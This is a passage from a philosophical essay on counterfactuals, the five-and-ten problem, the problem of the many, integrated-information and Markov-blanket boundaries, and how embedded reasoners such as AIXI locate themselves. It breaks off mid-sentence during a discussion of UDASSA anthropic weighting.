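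It may not even need a purpose. If you take the state of the world at this instant, close this contact instead of that one, change nothing else and apply the laws forwards, the display shows 63. That claim is complete because it spells out the alteration. The being can know it, and the corresponding claim for every other alteration, without preferring any of them. So step 3 is false if it means that what would have happened depends on what somebody doesn't know. It may be true in the weaker sense that nothing in an outside description determines which alteration "had they pressed 9" refers to. But this is the freedom to choose variables again, and as with Shagrir's gate, it doesn't come from ignorance.

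### The five-and-ten problem

So far the being has looked at the calculator from outside. When a reasoner asks about its own action, knowing more can make the question harder to answer. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that cares only about money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten.

Suppose that the agent has studied its own program and is certain it will take the five. One standard way to evaluate an action is to calculate how likely each result is, given that action. But here

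$$P(\text{gets }10 \mid \text{takes }10) = \frac{P(\text{takes }10\text{ and gets }10)}{P(\text{takes }10)} = \frac{0}{0},$$

so the calculation has no answer.

An agent that reasons by proof can do worse than that. Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent program spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if the agent takes five, it gets $x$, and if it takes ten, it gets $y$", where $x$ is greater than $y$. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. You would expect the search to fail, but with enough time it succeeds:

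1. Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes five, it gets five, and if it takes ten, it gets nothing".
2. Suppose that $P$ has a proof. The agent will find it and take the five.
3. It then gets five, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. In formal logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever the part after "if" is false. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
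5. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. The agent can prove this itself.
6. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any agent that can prove "if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true" can also prove $P$. With $\Box$ for "there is a proof that", the theorem is $\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$.
7. So the agent finds a proof of $P$ and takes the five.

None of these steps is a logical error, and further thought won't help the agent, because $P$ is true. Demski and Garrabrant admit they cheated slightly by having the agent take the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. If the agent instead acted on the first proof it found about either bill, its choice would depend on its search order.

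Self-knowledge spoils the agent's decision, but an onlooker who reads both programs and knows that the agent will take the five can still see that it is missing out on ten dollars. The universe program specifies what to pay an agent that takes the ten. Pearl's surgery, which replaces the agent program with the output "ten" and runs the rest, gives the same answer. So the problem doesn't support jollybard in the way it seems to, because the onlooker's complete knowledge of the programs doesn't destroy the counterfactual. The agent goes wrong by using the logician's "if" instead of "if I were to". Chris Leong, a LessWrong user who writes about decision theory, gives the same diagnosis.

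Readers of the forum version of Demski and Garrabrant's survey made two other suggestions. One was to use a weaker logic in which a false statement doesn't imply everything, which would block step 4. The other was that an agent can never be certain of its own program, so the probability of its taking the ten is never exactly zero. The fraction then has a value, but that value may mislead the agent. Suppose the agent would take the ten only if its arm malfunctioned, and 90% of malfunctions also destroy the bill. It would then value the ten-dollar bill at one dollar and take the five.

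### Suppositions that contradict arithmetic

If the agent is a deterministic program, its output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the value of 7 × 8. If it in fact takes the five, then "this program takes the ten when given this input" is false in every possible world, just as "7 × 8 is 54" is, whereas "they pressed 9" describes something that could have happened. Demski and Garrabrant call suppositions of this impossible kind counterlogicals, and point out that most existing accounts of counterfactuals can't handle them. Lewis's account has no worlds to compare, and it counts any counterfactual with an impossible supposition as true. "It would have got ten" and "it would have got nothing" are therefore both true, which doesn't help the agent choose.

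Maudlin's recipe doesn't help either. You can alter a robot's state so that its arm reaches for the ten, but then the robot has malfunctioned, and its program still has the same output. If a second robot runs the same program, moving the first robot's arm leaves the second taking the five, whereas a different output from the program would change what both do.

jollybard's argument doesn't need counterlogicals. To find out whether a calculator multiplies, you vary the keys or the contents of its memory. You never have to suppose that the same program does something different with the same input. That question arises for an agent that knows its program and its input and asks what would follow if it acted otherwise, so it is a problem about deliberation. It doesn't threaten the counterfactuals in step 2.

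Jessica Taylor, another LessWrong writer on decision theory, tries to do without impossible suppositions. She imagines a robot that learns that its program is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X, as it had to, yet it remembers feeling able to take Y. On the view she calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y, and its sense of having options was only its uncertainty, before acting, about what it would do.

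This is very close to jollybard's position, and Taylor held it before changing her mind. She was troubled that an option can be open from one agent's perspective and closed from another's, which makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another has chosen well. If nonrealism is right, there is no fact that could make the onlooker right in thinking that the agent is missing out on ten dollars.

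Taylor came to prefer the view that if the robot had taken Y, its program would have been a different one, B, and it would have seen B when it looked. Every world in this account is consistent, but what the robot sees depends on what it does later, so causes no longer always come before their effects. A critic objected that these worlds might be too strange to be useful. If an agent has learned over a lifetime to turn left, a world that produced an agent who turns right might be so different that its rewards don't show what turning right would bring here. Taylor replied that it's even stranger to imagine a program known to choose the best option choosing a worse one.

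### Explaining counterfactuals with counterfactuals

In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, Leong argues that people construct counterfactuals because they are useful. He asks why nobody constructs crazy ones, such as that the world would explode if he published his post. The natural answer, that people who thought like that would make bad decisions, compares how they would do in various possible worlds, so it already assumes which worlds are possible. If an agent considered only our own world and one with unicorns and fountains of gold, we would think it would do badly, but we would be judging it by our own list of possible worlds. Whatever list an agent starts with, it will tend to find that agents with the same list choose best.

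Leong concludes that counterfactuals are a basic part of how we think and that we can explain them only by using them. He accepts this circularity because the alternative may be a chain of reasons that ends in something with no justification. He later offered a $1,000 prize for work on the idea. The winner, a user called tailcalled, argued in *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* that people make up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and the causal structure of the world affects which survive. The organisms that reasoned badly really existed and left fewer descendants, so nobody has to imagine them.

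Taylor replied to Leong that Pearl's models already treat the agent as free, since they set its action from outside. She thinks the hard part is reconciling this with the agent's belief that it is a physical thing, and that we can do so by carefully distinguishing "my action" from "the action of the computer that embodies me", along with the interventions on each. She also argued that testing theories involves choice. If one theory implies that all swans are white and another that there are black swans on a particular lake, you have to choose to look at that lake. Leong took this as more evidence that counterfactuals are fundamental, but thought that choice was unnecessary, because we can say what an experiment would show even if nobody could have run it. Taylor thought the two formulations were roughly equivalent. The calculator example supports Leong's view, because the being can work out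 the 63 without supposing that anyone was free to press a different key.

Even if Leong is right about the circle, it doesn't follow that counterfactuals depend on a reasoner. You can't explain "and" without relying on "and" or something equivalent, but it can still be cold and windy on a planet where nobody lives. Price considers a similar objection to the agency theory, that "bringing about" is already a causal idea and so can't be the source of our concept of a cause. He answers that our ancestors only had to *be* agents, not think of themselves as agents. Trying things out could likewise lead creatures to reason about what would happen, long before any of them had the idea of a counterfactual.

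jollybard needs some counterfactuals to hold without qualification too. "A being that knew everything would have no alternatives to consider" is a counterfactual, and one about a being that jollybard doubts is possible. If it holds only relative to jollybard's own limited knowledge, it can't tell us what the world is like apart from anyone's limited knowledge.

### Choosing as not knowing who you are

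jollybard explains which system you are by counterfactuals, and counterfactuals by a reasoner who doesn't yet know what it will do. In a short post that he labels half-baked, Antoine de Scorraille reverses the order. Whichever action the robot Emmy takes, she will turn out to have been the kind of agent that takes it, say a five-taker or a ten-taker. While she is deliberating, she can't tell which kind she is. Once she can confidently say "I'm about to take the ten", she has already chosen. He infers that uncertainty about which agent you are is "the essence of any choice".

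The comparison with Bostrom's dungeon is imperfect. All hundred prisoners exist, but there is only one Emmy, so what she doesn't know is an ordinary fact about the world, or a mathematical fact about her program. Her uncertainty would be self-locating only if there were both agents who take the ten and agents who don't, and their experiences had been the same so far, as might happen in a very large universe. Emmy also makes herself a ten-taker by taking the ten, and a prisoner has no such control over the color of his cell.

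A commenter called dadadarren objected that the question "Which of these agents am I?" mixes two perspectives. Emmy knows who she is and is free to choose from her own perspective, but from an onlooker's, physics determines what she does and she has no choice. The list of agents comes from the onlooker's perspective and the "I" comes from Emmy's, so on this view the question can't be answered from either one.

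If both proposals are about what makes certain facts true, together they form a circle. Which system you are depends on which algorithms the candidates run, and that depends on counterfactuals. Counterfactuals in turn depend on somebody's uncertainty about what to do, which is uncertainty about which agent that person is. Leong allows beliefs to justify each other, as the statements of two witnesses can, but this doesn't extend to the circle here, because two facts can't each be the reason that the other exists.

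The circle closes only if "which agent am I?" means the same thing at both ends, and it doesn't. De Scorraille's Emmy wonders what kind of agent she is. The heavy brain and the triple brain run the same mind, so they are the same kind of agent in that sense, and each wants to know which hardware it has. Emmy could establish that she is a ten-taker and still not know which of two identical robots she is. The circle also needs step 3 to link counterfactuals to somebody's uncertainty. Without that step, Emmy may still deliberate without knowing what kind of agent she is, but what would have happened if her arm had reached for the other bill doesn't depend on her uncertainty.

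## Where one observer stops and another begins

When Emmy wonders which of two identical robots she is, she assumes there are two candidates. Even when one person is alone in a room, it's hard to justify counting only one observer. Your brain constantly exchanges atoms with your blood, so at any moment some atoms are neither clearly part of it nor clearly outside it. If there are only 100 of these atoms, including or leaving out each one gives $2^{100}$ possible collections, or about $10^{30}$. Every collection is shaped like a brain and contains all your neurons, and nothing seems to make one of them *the* brain that has your point of view.

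Philosophers call this the problem of the many. Peter Unger and Peter Geach both published versions of it in 1980. The usual example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, is a cloud. A cloud is a swarm of droplets that gradually thins out, though its edge looks sharp from the ground, so a great many sets of droplets have an equal claim to be the cloud. Everybody sees one cloud, but there are millions if all of these sets are clouds and none if none of them is.

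There are several tolerable answers for clouds. David Lewis suggested that we don't usually count by strict identity. If two roads merge for a short stretch and you cross there, we would say you crossed one road. In the same way, a million almost identical clouds count as one. Others say that "cloud" is vague. Each way of making the word precise picks out exactly one set of droplets, so "there is one cloud" is true whichever way you choose, although no particular set is definitely the cloud. Openshaw, in *Thinking about Many*, accepts that there are many objects and argues that we can still think about a single one of them. That may work for a coffee cup. It's less clear how it works for "I", because if all the candidates can think, they all think "I" at the same moment.

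### Too many subjects

Cutter, in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, uses the puzzle against physicalism, the view that physical facts ground all the facts about consciousness. One version of the argument, in which the candidates are human-body-shaped or brain-shaped collections of atoms, goes like this:

1. There is only one conscious being where you are, namely you.
2. If physicalism is true, at least one candidate is conscious, because there is nothing else for you to be.
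3. If physicalism is true and one candidate is conscious, then many are.
4. So physicalism is false.

The third premise rests mainly on how little the candidates differ. If one of them is in agony and another feels nothing, physicalism implies that this difference consists in an atom or two. A tiny difference can *cause* a huge one, as when one more straw breaks a camel's back, but a huge difference, such as that between a healthy camel and one with a shattered spine, can't *consist* in a tiny one.

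Physicalists can deny the first premise and accept that there are many subjects. Cutter objects on moral grounds that larger people contain vastly more candidates, so if two patients are in equal pain and you have one painkiller, this view implies that you should give it to the larger patient. A physicalist might answer that all the candidates share a single pain. Cutter replies that the same problem arises for pains, since for any brain event that might be your pain, there is a slightly smaller event that leaves out the movement of one particle.

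This reply is weaker than the rest of his case. A million overlapping clouds don't produce a million times as much rain, because the same droplets fall whichever clouds you say they belong to. If the amount of pain is like the amount of rain, many overlapping subjects needn't suffer more than one subject would. Cutter rejects views on which subjects matter only as containers for experiences, and thinks it would be worse if a second person had to feel the same pain. But he is imagining a second person who could have been spared, and nobody can spare one of the overlapping subjects without sparing the others.

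The philosopher Ted Sider responds that "conscious" works like "house". Your house minus one window would be a house if it stood alone, but it isn't one while it's part of something bigger that otherwise qualifies as a house. In the same way, your brain minus one neuron isn't conscious because it's part of something bigger that otherwise qualifies as conscious. Cutter calls this "a wretched subterfuge", because the smaller thing is exactly like something in agony, and refusing to apply the word "agony" to it doesn't improve its condition.

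A physicalist could also say that exactly one candidate is conscious, but it's vague which. If vagueness means that there is no fact of the matter, then for each candidate there is no fact about whether it has vivid experiences or none at all. Cutter doubts that such indeterminacy ever occurs, even in a garden snail that might have faint feelings, and he thinks it's clearly impossible when the alternatives are intense pain and no experience. If vagueness is instead unavoidable ignorance about exactly what our words apply to, then what "conscious" applies to depends on tiny details of how people speak. With slightly different habits of speech, we would have used "conscious" for a property that we didn't have, which is hard to believe.

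Finally, you can deny that most of these collections make up an object. On one such view, only elementary particles and living organisms exist. Cutter concedes that this view, by denying that there are any brains, probably avoids every version of his argument, but he sees little else in its favour.

Cutter prefers dualism, the view that facts about consciousness are basic, as physical facts are. A law of nature could link all the candidates to one immaterial subject, or give the experiences to one candidate at random. Either law would make anthropic binding basic in the sense that jollybard denies. But Cutter admits that dualist laws could equally well produce too many subjects. He conjectures that they don't, because on the common-sense view there is only one, but dualism itself doesn't explain why there would be only one.

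### Why you aren't part of a whale

If there are many conscious things wherever a person sits, there should be more of them in a bigger person. Builes and Hare (2023), in *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?*, ask whether your own size is therefore evidence about metaphysics. They combine three views:

- Any collection of material things makes up a further thing. Barack Obama's sunglasses and the planet Jupiter together make up an object, though nobody has a name for it.
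- People are material things with a finite number of smallest parts.
- Whether a thing is conscious depends only on how it is in itself, and not on its surroundings or on what it would do if things were different.

If Obama had never had a particular one of his skin cells, he would still be conscious, and he would be exactly as the rest of him is now. The last of the three views therefore implies that the rest of him, without that cell, is conscious now. The same argument works for leaving out nearly any other small piece of him.

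A thing with $n$ smallest parts has $2^n - 1$ parts, because each smallest part can be included or left out, and leaving them all out doesn't count. Adding one smallest part therefore slightly more than doubles the total. Builes and Hare call the two philosophers Heavy and Light, and Heavy weighs about 20 kg more. At roughly $10^{26}$ atoms per kilogram, Heavy has $2 \times 10^{27}$ more atoms than Light and at least $2^{2 \times 10^{27}}$ times as many parts. Builes and Hare don't know what fraction of the parts are conscious, but they think it safe to assume that $M$, the ratio of Heavy's conscious parts to Light's, is also enormous.

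They explain the next step with an example in which you know you are in either the West Prison or the East Prison. There is an even chance that the West holds 99 times as many prisoners as the East or that the two hold the same number. If you learn that you're in the East, the probability of the lopsided hypothesis drops from 1/2 to 1/51, because on that hypothesis you would almost certainly have been in the West. If you learn that you're in the West, it rises to 99/149, or about 66%.

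Suppose Heavy and Light both start out with a credence of 1/2 in the combination of views. When Light takes into account being Light, it falls to

$$P(\text{the three views} \mid \text{I am near Light}) = \frac{2}{M+3},$$

which is practically zero, while Heavy's rises to about 2/3. But Heavy should go on to consider the most massive human alive, who has far more parts than everyone else put together, and that person should consider the largest whale. In the end, only the whale has any reason to believe the three views.

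This problem remains even if you leave whales out of the reference class because they presumably don't wonder which observer they are. The most massive human is still in it, so nearly everybody still gets overwhelming evidence from weighing themselves. Requiring an observer to satisfy counterfactuals, as anyone who thinks observers are algorithms should, doesn't help much either. That requirement contradicts the last of the three views, but if you ask Obama a question, everything in him except one skin cell would still respond just as he would. To reduce the number of observers, you need a rule like Sider's, which can disqualify a thing for being part of something bigger.

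The inference is most doubtful where it treats the parts of one body like prisoners. One prisoner can be right when another is wrong because each has his own thoughts, whereas the conscious parts of Heavy share the same neurons and thoughts, so they are right or wrong together. Counting each part as a separate chance of being Heavy is a choice about anthropic weight, and a different choice gives a much less extreme result. If anthropic weight were proportional to mass, with each gram counted once however many thinkers it belonged to, an 80 kg person would have only 4/3 the anthropic weight of a 60 kg person.

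Heavy avoids the problem in a similar way. All the conscious parts of Heavy are directly aware of the same things, so "which one conscious being is aware of these things?" has no answer. The only sensible question is whether the beings aware of these things are the parts of Heavy or the parts of Light, and each possibility has probability 1/2. Light instead holds that learning where you are should never change your beliefs about what the world is like. This is harder to accept, because it also means the prisoner in the East can't conclude anything about how the prisoners are distributed.

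On Heavy's view, we should count separate fields of awareness and ignore how many overlapping objects share each one. That is a reasonable way to deal with stray atoms, but it doesn't settle whether the triple brain has one field of awareness or three. To settle that, we need a way to find the boundaries of an observer.

### Three tests for a boundary

Some definitions of an observer assume a boundary. In *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*, Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025) define a minimal observer as a system with inputs, internal states, outputs that affect later inputs, and a boundary between inside and outside. By this definition, a thermostat is an observer but an electron isn't. However, they also hold that without observers there is no clear distinction between internal and external space. If observers and boundaries each depend on the other, we can't use either to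 find the other.

**Integrated information.** Tononi's integrated information theory has an explicit procedure for finding boundaries. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. List the units and their possible states. Put the system into every possible state and record how likely each next state is, while holding everything outside it fixed.
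2. Find the next state $s'$ that the present state $s$ most specifically selects.
3. Cut the system into parts by replacing some of the signals between them with random noise, and measure how much less likely $s'$ becomes:

$$\varphi_e = p(s' \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s)}{p_{\text{cut}}(s' \mid s)}.$$

4. Do the corresponding calculation for the state's most specific cause, and take the smaller of the two results.
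5. Use the cut that does the least damage relative to the most it could have done. The result for this cut is the system's integrated information, $\varphi_s$.
6. Compare all the candidate systems, keep the one with the highest $\varphi_s$, discard every candidate that overlaps it, and repeat with what remains.

For example, suppose that two switches each copy the other's last position, and both are on. Both will still be on at the next step. If you replace the signal from the left switch to the right one with noise, the chance that both will be on falls from 1 to 1/2, so the cut loses $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit.

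The last step of the procedure is the exclusion rule. Under this rule, if units A, B and C form a conscious system, A and B can't also form one by themselves. Early versions of the theory lacked the rule and let conscious systems overlap, as *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) recounts. According to *Consciousness* (2014), the rule was added so that the difference one part makes isn't counted more than once.

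Marshall and colleagues demonstrate the rule on eight simulated units. A single unit with a strong connection to itself has the highest score, 0.49, followed by a cluster of five with 0.12 and a pair with 0.06. Several other groups score above zero but don't count, because each overlaps a group with a higher score. A score as low as the pair's is enough if every overlapping group scores lower.

This seems to be what the problem of the many requires, since one of the $10^{30}$ candidate brains will presumably have the highest score. But that score may be only slightly higher than the next one, and the theory still implies that the first brain is conscious and the second isn't. Cutter's objections to Sider apply here too. A single atom can make the difference between rich experience and none, and a brain that would be conscious on its own loses its experience if it is part of something with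 a slightly higher score.

The maximum also need not be unique. When overlapping systems tie, Marshall and colleagues rule out all of them and choose the next best system without an equal, as does *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022). So if three overlapping groups of neurons tie for first place, none of them is conscious, but a slight change to one connection could make one of them conscious. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* objects that the exclusion rule doesn't help when the theory doesn't determine which experience a system has. *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (2019), which predates the formula above, argues that phi is not well-defined for physical systems in general.

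Anyone using the procedure must first choose the units, their possible states and a level of detail. Marshall and colleagues say the search should in principle cover different levels of detail too, but they keep to one for simplicity. The procedure also relies on counterfactuals from its first step.

**Markov blankets.** A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically. Once you know the blanket's state, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. If $\mu$ is the inside, $\eta$ the outside and $b$ the blanket, the condition is

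$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b).$$

Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in his work on probabilistic reasoning, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston has used it to describe the boundary of a living thing. For a simple robot, the blanket might consist of its sensors and motors. If you know exactly what they are doing, knowing the weather outside tells you nothing more about the robot's circuits.

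You have to choose the variables first, but the formula itself contains no counterfactuals. The probabilities in it could be frequencies, in which case somebody has to choose the period over which to collect them. They could describe what would happen if we ran the system many times, which brings the counterfactuals back. Or they could be someone's degrees of belief, in which case a being that knew everything would give every actual state a probability of 1, and the condition would hold for every boundary. Blankets defined by degrees of belief therefore depend on ignorance, as jollybard thought algorithms did.

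**Agents.** *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, a person who wanted to be warm would soon stop using it. An ordinary thermostat would keep turning the heater on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent.

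The definition is explicitly counterfactual. It also requires choosing which variables are actions and which are results, and how much of a system's history to include. If the thermostat's designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. An agent's boundary can therefore include designers who finished their work years ago. Even a perfect test for agency might miss some observers, because someone who couldn't act or adapt could still wonder which observer they were.

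### Three processors and a vote

Let each of the triple brain's processors hold a single bit, and at each step let all three take the value that the majority held at the step before. Suppose they all hold 1. They will certainly all hold 1 at the next step. Now replace the signals from one processor to the other two with noise. Those two still agree and outvote it, so the probability of the next state is still 1, and

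$$\varphi_e = 1 \cdot \log_2 \frac{1}{1} = 0.$$

A system has only as much integrated information as its weakest cut allows, so the three processors together have none. Each pair of processors also has none, because the third processor's vote always makes one of the pair redundant.

Real processors have many parts, and those within a single processor may well be integrated. But as long as the processors agree and affect one another only through the vote, no system that spans more than one of them can score above zero. By this test, if each processor has some integration of its own, the triple brain contains at least three observers, and possibly more, because the procedure can also divide a single processor into several observers.

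The answer can change if one processor fails. Suppose C holds 0 while A and B still hold 1. Neither A nor B is redundant now, since it takes both their votes to outvote C. If you replace A's signal to B with noise, B has only an even chance of holding 1 at the next step, a loss of 1 bit. Replacing B's signal to A has the same effect. The pair now has integrated information. If it has more than any system that overlaps it, A and B become one observer until C recovers, although the body moves exactly as it would have anyway.

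The Markov blanket condition allows too many boundaries. You can separate one processor's inner workings from everything else with its inputs and its vote. You can also draw a blanket around any two processors, or all three, using their shared inputs and the votes or the final output. All seven possible groupings meet the condition, and it has no counterpart to the exclusion rule for choosing between them. If the hardware never makes random errors, the condition is even less informative, because the inputs then fix what every processor does, leaving no variation to test for independence.

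The test for agents favours counting one agent. Suppose the program can learn, and somebody changes the world so that food comes from moving left instead of right. All three processors adjust in the same way, and the body starts to go left. Now suppose somebody changes only the effect of one processor's vote, for example by making a dissenting vote from B charge the battery. An ordinary program wouldn't take advantage of this, because it learns from what the body does and has no record of which processor it is running on. So the body's movements count as actions under the test, but the individual votes don't. If the program did keep track of its own votes, each processor might count as an agent too.

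The tests disagree partly because they measure different things, and none measures a point of view directly. Before using them to count one observer or three, you need a reason to think that integration or adaptation is what gives a system a point of view. All the tests start from a list of variables someone has chosen, but that choice doesn't always decide the result. For example, once we have described the processors and the vote, we don't get to choose whether cutting a wire changes what happens next.

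### Physics without observers

In *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*, Azhar and Linnemann (2024) think that physicists can do without a definition of an observer. According to Carter's anthropic principle, the conditions needed for "our presence as observers" limit what we can expect to observe. Azhar and Linnemann argue that this phrase has no unique meaning in our best physical theories, which are effective theories that each work only within a limited range of scales. The standard model of cosmology, for example, has a variable for the energy density at each point but nothing that corresponds to a person.

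Azhar and Linnemann illustrate the problem with Joe, a 24-year-old from Cambridge. Joe wouldn't exist if his grandparents had never met, but that shouldn't affect what a cosmologist can expect to see. If you remove all the irrelevant conditions, none of the rest are about Joe or any other observer. They therefore replace "our presence as observers" with the presence of something the theory can describe, which they call $\delta$. It should be as specific about our situation as the theory allows.

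In their view, successful anthropic arguments have always done this. Carter estimated that the universe is roughly 10 billion years old by reasoning that if it were much younger, stars wouldn't yet have made the heavier elements, and if it were much older, few stars would still have enough energy to keep anyone alive. The calculation uses heavy elements and bright stars, and would be the same if they had never led to life. Similarly, John Barrow and Frank Tipler derived a limit on the strengths of two of nature's forces from the requirement that carbon nuclei be stable, without defining an observer.

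The replacement also makes some probabilities easier to define. If a theory can't express "life exists", it's unclear what the probability of life given that theory could be, much as Burock argued about "I observe a white room". The probability of heavy elements is at least well defined. Burock concluded that anthropic reasoning should stop treating observers as special, and Azhar and Linnemann's version shows how much of that reasoning still works when the theory no longer has to mention observers.

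What survives can't help you work out which of the two brains you are, because there are heavy elements and bright stars either way. A more detailed theory could describe the processors, but it wouldn't settle whether to count them as one observer or three. Azhar and Linnemann's principle also keeps the "we" in "what we can expect to observe". They say this word needs no further explanation because it refers to us, the people who carry out the experiments and think about the results. That is reasonable in cosmology, where everyone sees the same universe, but the heavy brain and the triple brain will see different model numbers in the mirror, and each wants to know which to expect.

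## How a reasoner inside the world can locate itself

Each of the two brains can look for the simplest theory that fits everything it has observed. But to predict which number it will read in the mirror, it needs a theory that includes its own position in the laboratory. Several proposals try to measure this extra information, and most of them use the same mathematics.

### Short programs and AIXI's channels

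The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, gives every string of symbols a probability before any evidence comes in. Take a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program, and write a program for it by flipping a coin for each bit. The probability of a string $s$ is the chance that your program prints $s$:

$$P_U(s) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=s} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

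where $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. If one 10-bit program and two 12-bit programs print $s$, and no others do, its probability is $1/1024 + 2/4096$, or about 0.0015. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total over all strings from exceeding 1.)

Simple strings get more probability because they have shorter programs. A program that prints a million zeros needs only a few dozen bits, since it has to contain little besides the number one million. Printing the results of a million coin flips almost always takes a program of about a million bits. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Jürgen Schmidhuber applied this idea to the universe, arguing that its history is so regular that a short program probably computes it.

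AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal learner, uses a version of this prior with two channels. Its programs read the agent's actions $a$ and print its percepts $e$ (observations and rewards). Up to a constant factor, the probability of a series of percepts is

$$\xi(e \,\|\, a) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,a)=e} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The person who sets up the model stipulates AIXI's anthropic binding by deciding that one string is what the agent sees and the other is what it does. Nothing in the formula determines whose percepts these are. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the agent a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in its environment can overwrite its policy. It can't consider that a falling brick might change how it makes decisions.

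AIXI still has something like beliefs about its location, because stipulating its input channel doesn't settle where in the world its percepts come from. Suppose its percepts so far would fit either of two robots in the same laboratory. A program that simulates the laboratory has to print one stream of percepts, so it needs an instruction such as "read camera 1" or "read camera 2". AIXI divides its credence between the two kinds of program until it looks in a mirror and can rule one kind out.

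### Putting AIXI inside its world

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to stop treating its actions as special. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent they call joint AIXI, which expects a single program to produce the whole history of actions and percepts, so it can learn about itself the same way it learns about everything else.

This has a drawback even in very simple environments. If an environment just repeats the agent's last action back to it as a reward, a person would notice the pattern within seconds. But Wyeth and Hutter show that for some endless series of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct percepts shrinks to zero. No computer program could generate such a series, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. They also show that rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to 1 lets the model learn any deterministic environment.

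AIXI fails here because it is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already removed that obstacle with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the oracle. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, though the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

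Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build on these oracles to describe agents that predict each other and themselves. Their agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. So an action is evidence about which universe the agent is in. Suppose you and your twin each have to decide whether to cooperate, and you think it equally likely that you both cooperate 90% of the time or that you both do so 10% of the time. Before you act, you expect your twin to cooperate with probability 0.5. If you find yourself cooperating, the first possibility rises to 0.9, and your estimate for your twin becomes

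$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

An AIXI-like agent that learns only from its percepts would have stayed at 0.5.

These agents are embedded in the sense that they expect the world to explain their behaviour. But a "universe" here is a probability distribution over the history of *one* agent, which Meulemans and colleagues call the ego-agent. If two identical robots share a room, the theory has a separate history for each, and someone has to specify which one is meant. An agent can use its resemblance to its twin to predict what the twin will do, but "which twin am I?" isn't about anything in its history.

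An older proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removes the channels. In its most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. This seems to Wyeth and Hutter to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. It also leaves the problem of anthropic binding unsolved, because nothing on the tape marks which bits are you.

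### Bridges between a model and an experience

Rob Bensinger, who worked on the problem with Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "bridge hypothesis" for a claim that connects what an agent experiences to something in its physical model. Emmy's model of the laboratory may accurately describe the voltages in every transistor, but it doesn't include her experience of seeing red. To connect the two, she needs a further claim, such as "I see red when the voltage in register 5 is high".

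It's hard to say how plausible she should find each possible bridge before she has any evidence. "I see red when there is a tomato in front of the camera" may fit her experience as well as the bridge that refers to register 5, and it's simpler. She could tell the two apart by covering the lens. But a prior that favours simple bridges may still favour bad ones, and a prior that allows only register 5 will mislead her after an engineer moves her visual memory to another chip. If a second robot has had exactly the same experiences, its register 5 fits as well as hers. The evidence then can't distinguish the bridge to her register from the bridge to the other robot's, and her credence in each depends entirely on the prior.

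Hutter proposed a prior in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009). He adds the length of the observer's location to the length of the theory:

$$\text{Length(initial state)} + \text{Length(laws)} + \text{Length(location)},$$

and prefers the theory with the smallest total. Without the location, the winner would be a multiverse that contains every possible history, because a tiny program can list them all. Such a theory predicts nothing, a defect that *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) calls fatal to multiverse theories. With the location included, it loses its advantage. To pick your own history out of a list of all histories, you have to spell out practically the whole of it.

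An address in an ordinary universe is short, since doubling the number of places where you might be adds only one bit. Hutter can therefore accept theories in which the universe is enormous and we live somewhere unremarkable.

### Weighing observers by the length of their address

Wei Dai, writing on the everything-list mailing list, turned this kind of accounting into a rule for anthropic weight. Hal Finney explained the rule in *Summary of UDASSA* (UDASSA stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"). Paul Christiano seems to have reached the same idea independently in a 2011 LessWrong post, *The Absolute Self-Selection Assumption*.

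The rule applies to observer moments, which are stretches of experience too short to contain noticeable change. It assumes that a string of bits can describe each one completely. Under the rule, an observer moment's anthropic weight is the universal prior of its string, and an observer should reason as if its present moment were drawn at random with those weights.

Finney strongly suspected that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts. The first part computes a universe, and the second finds an observer in it and prints that observer's state. If the first part takes $L$ bits and the second takes $a$ bits, the program contributes $2^{-(L+a)}$ to that observer's weight.

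Suppose there are $2^{20}$ positions in a universe, or about a million, and you occupy one of them. Picking it out takes 20 yes-or-no answers, so the address costs about 20 bits and your weight is $2^{-(L+20)}$. If an exact copy of you occupies another position, a second program prints the same string, and together the two contribute

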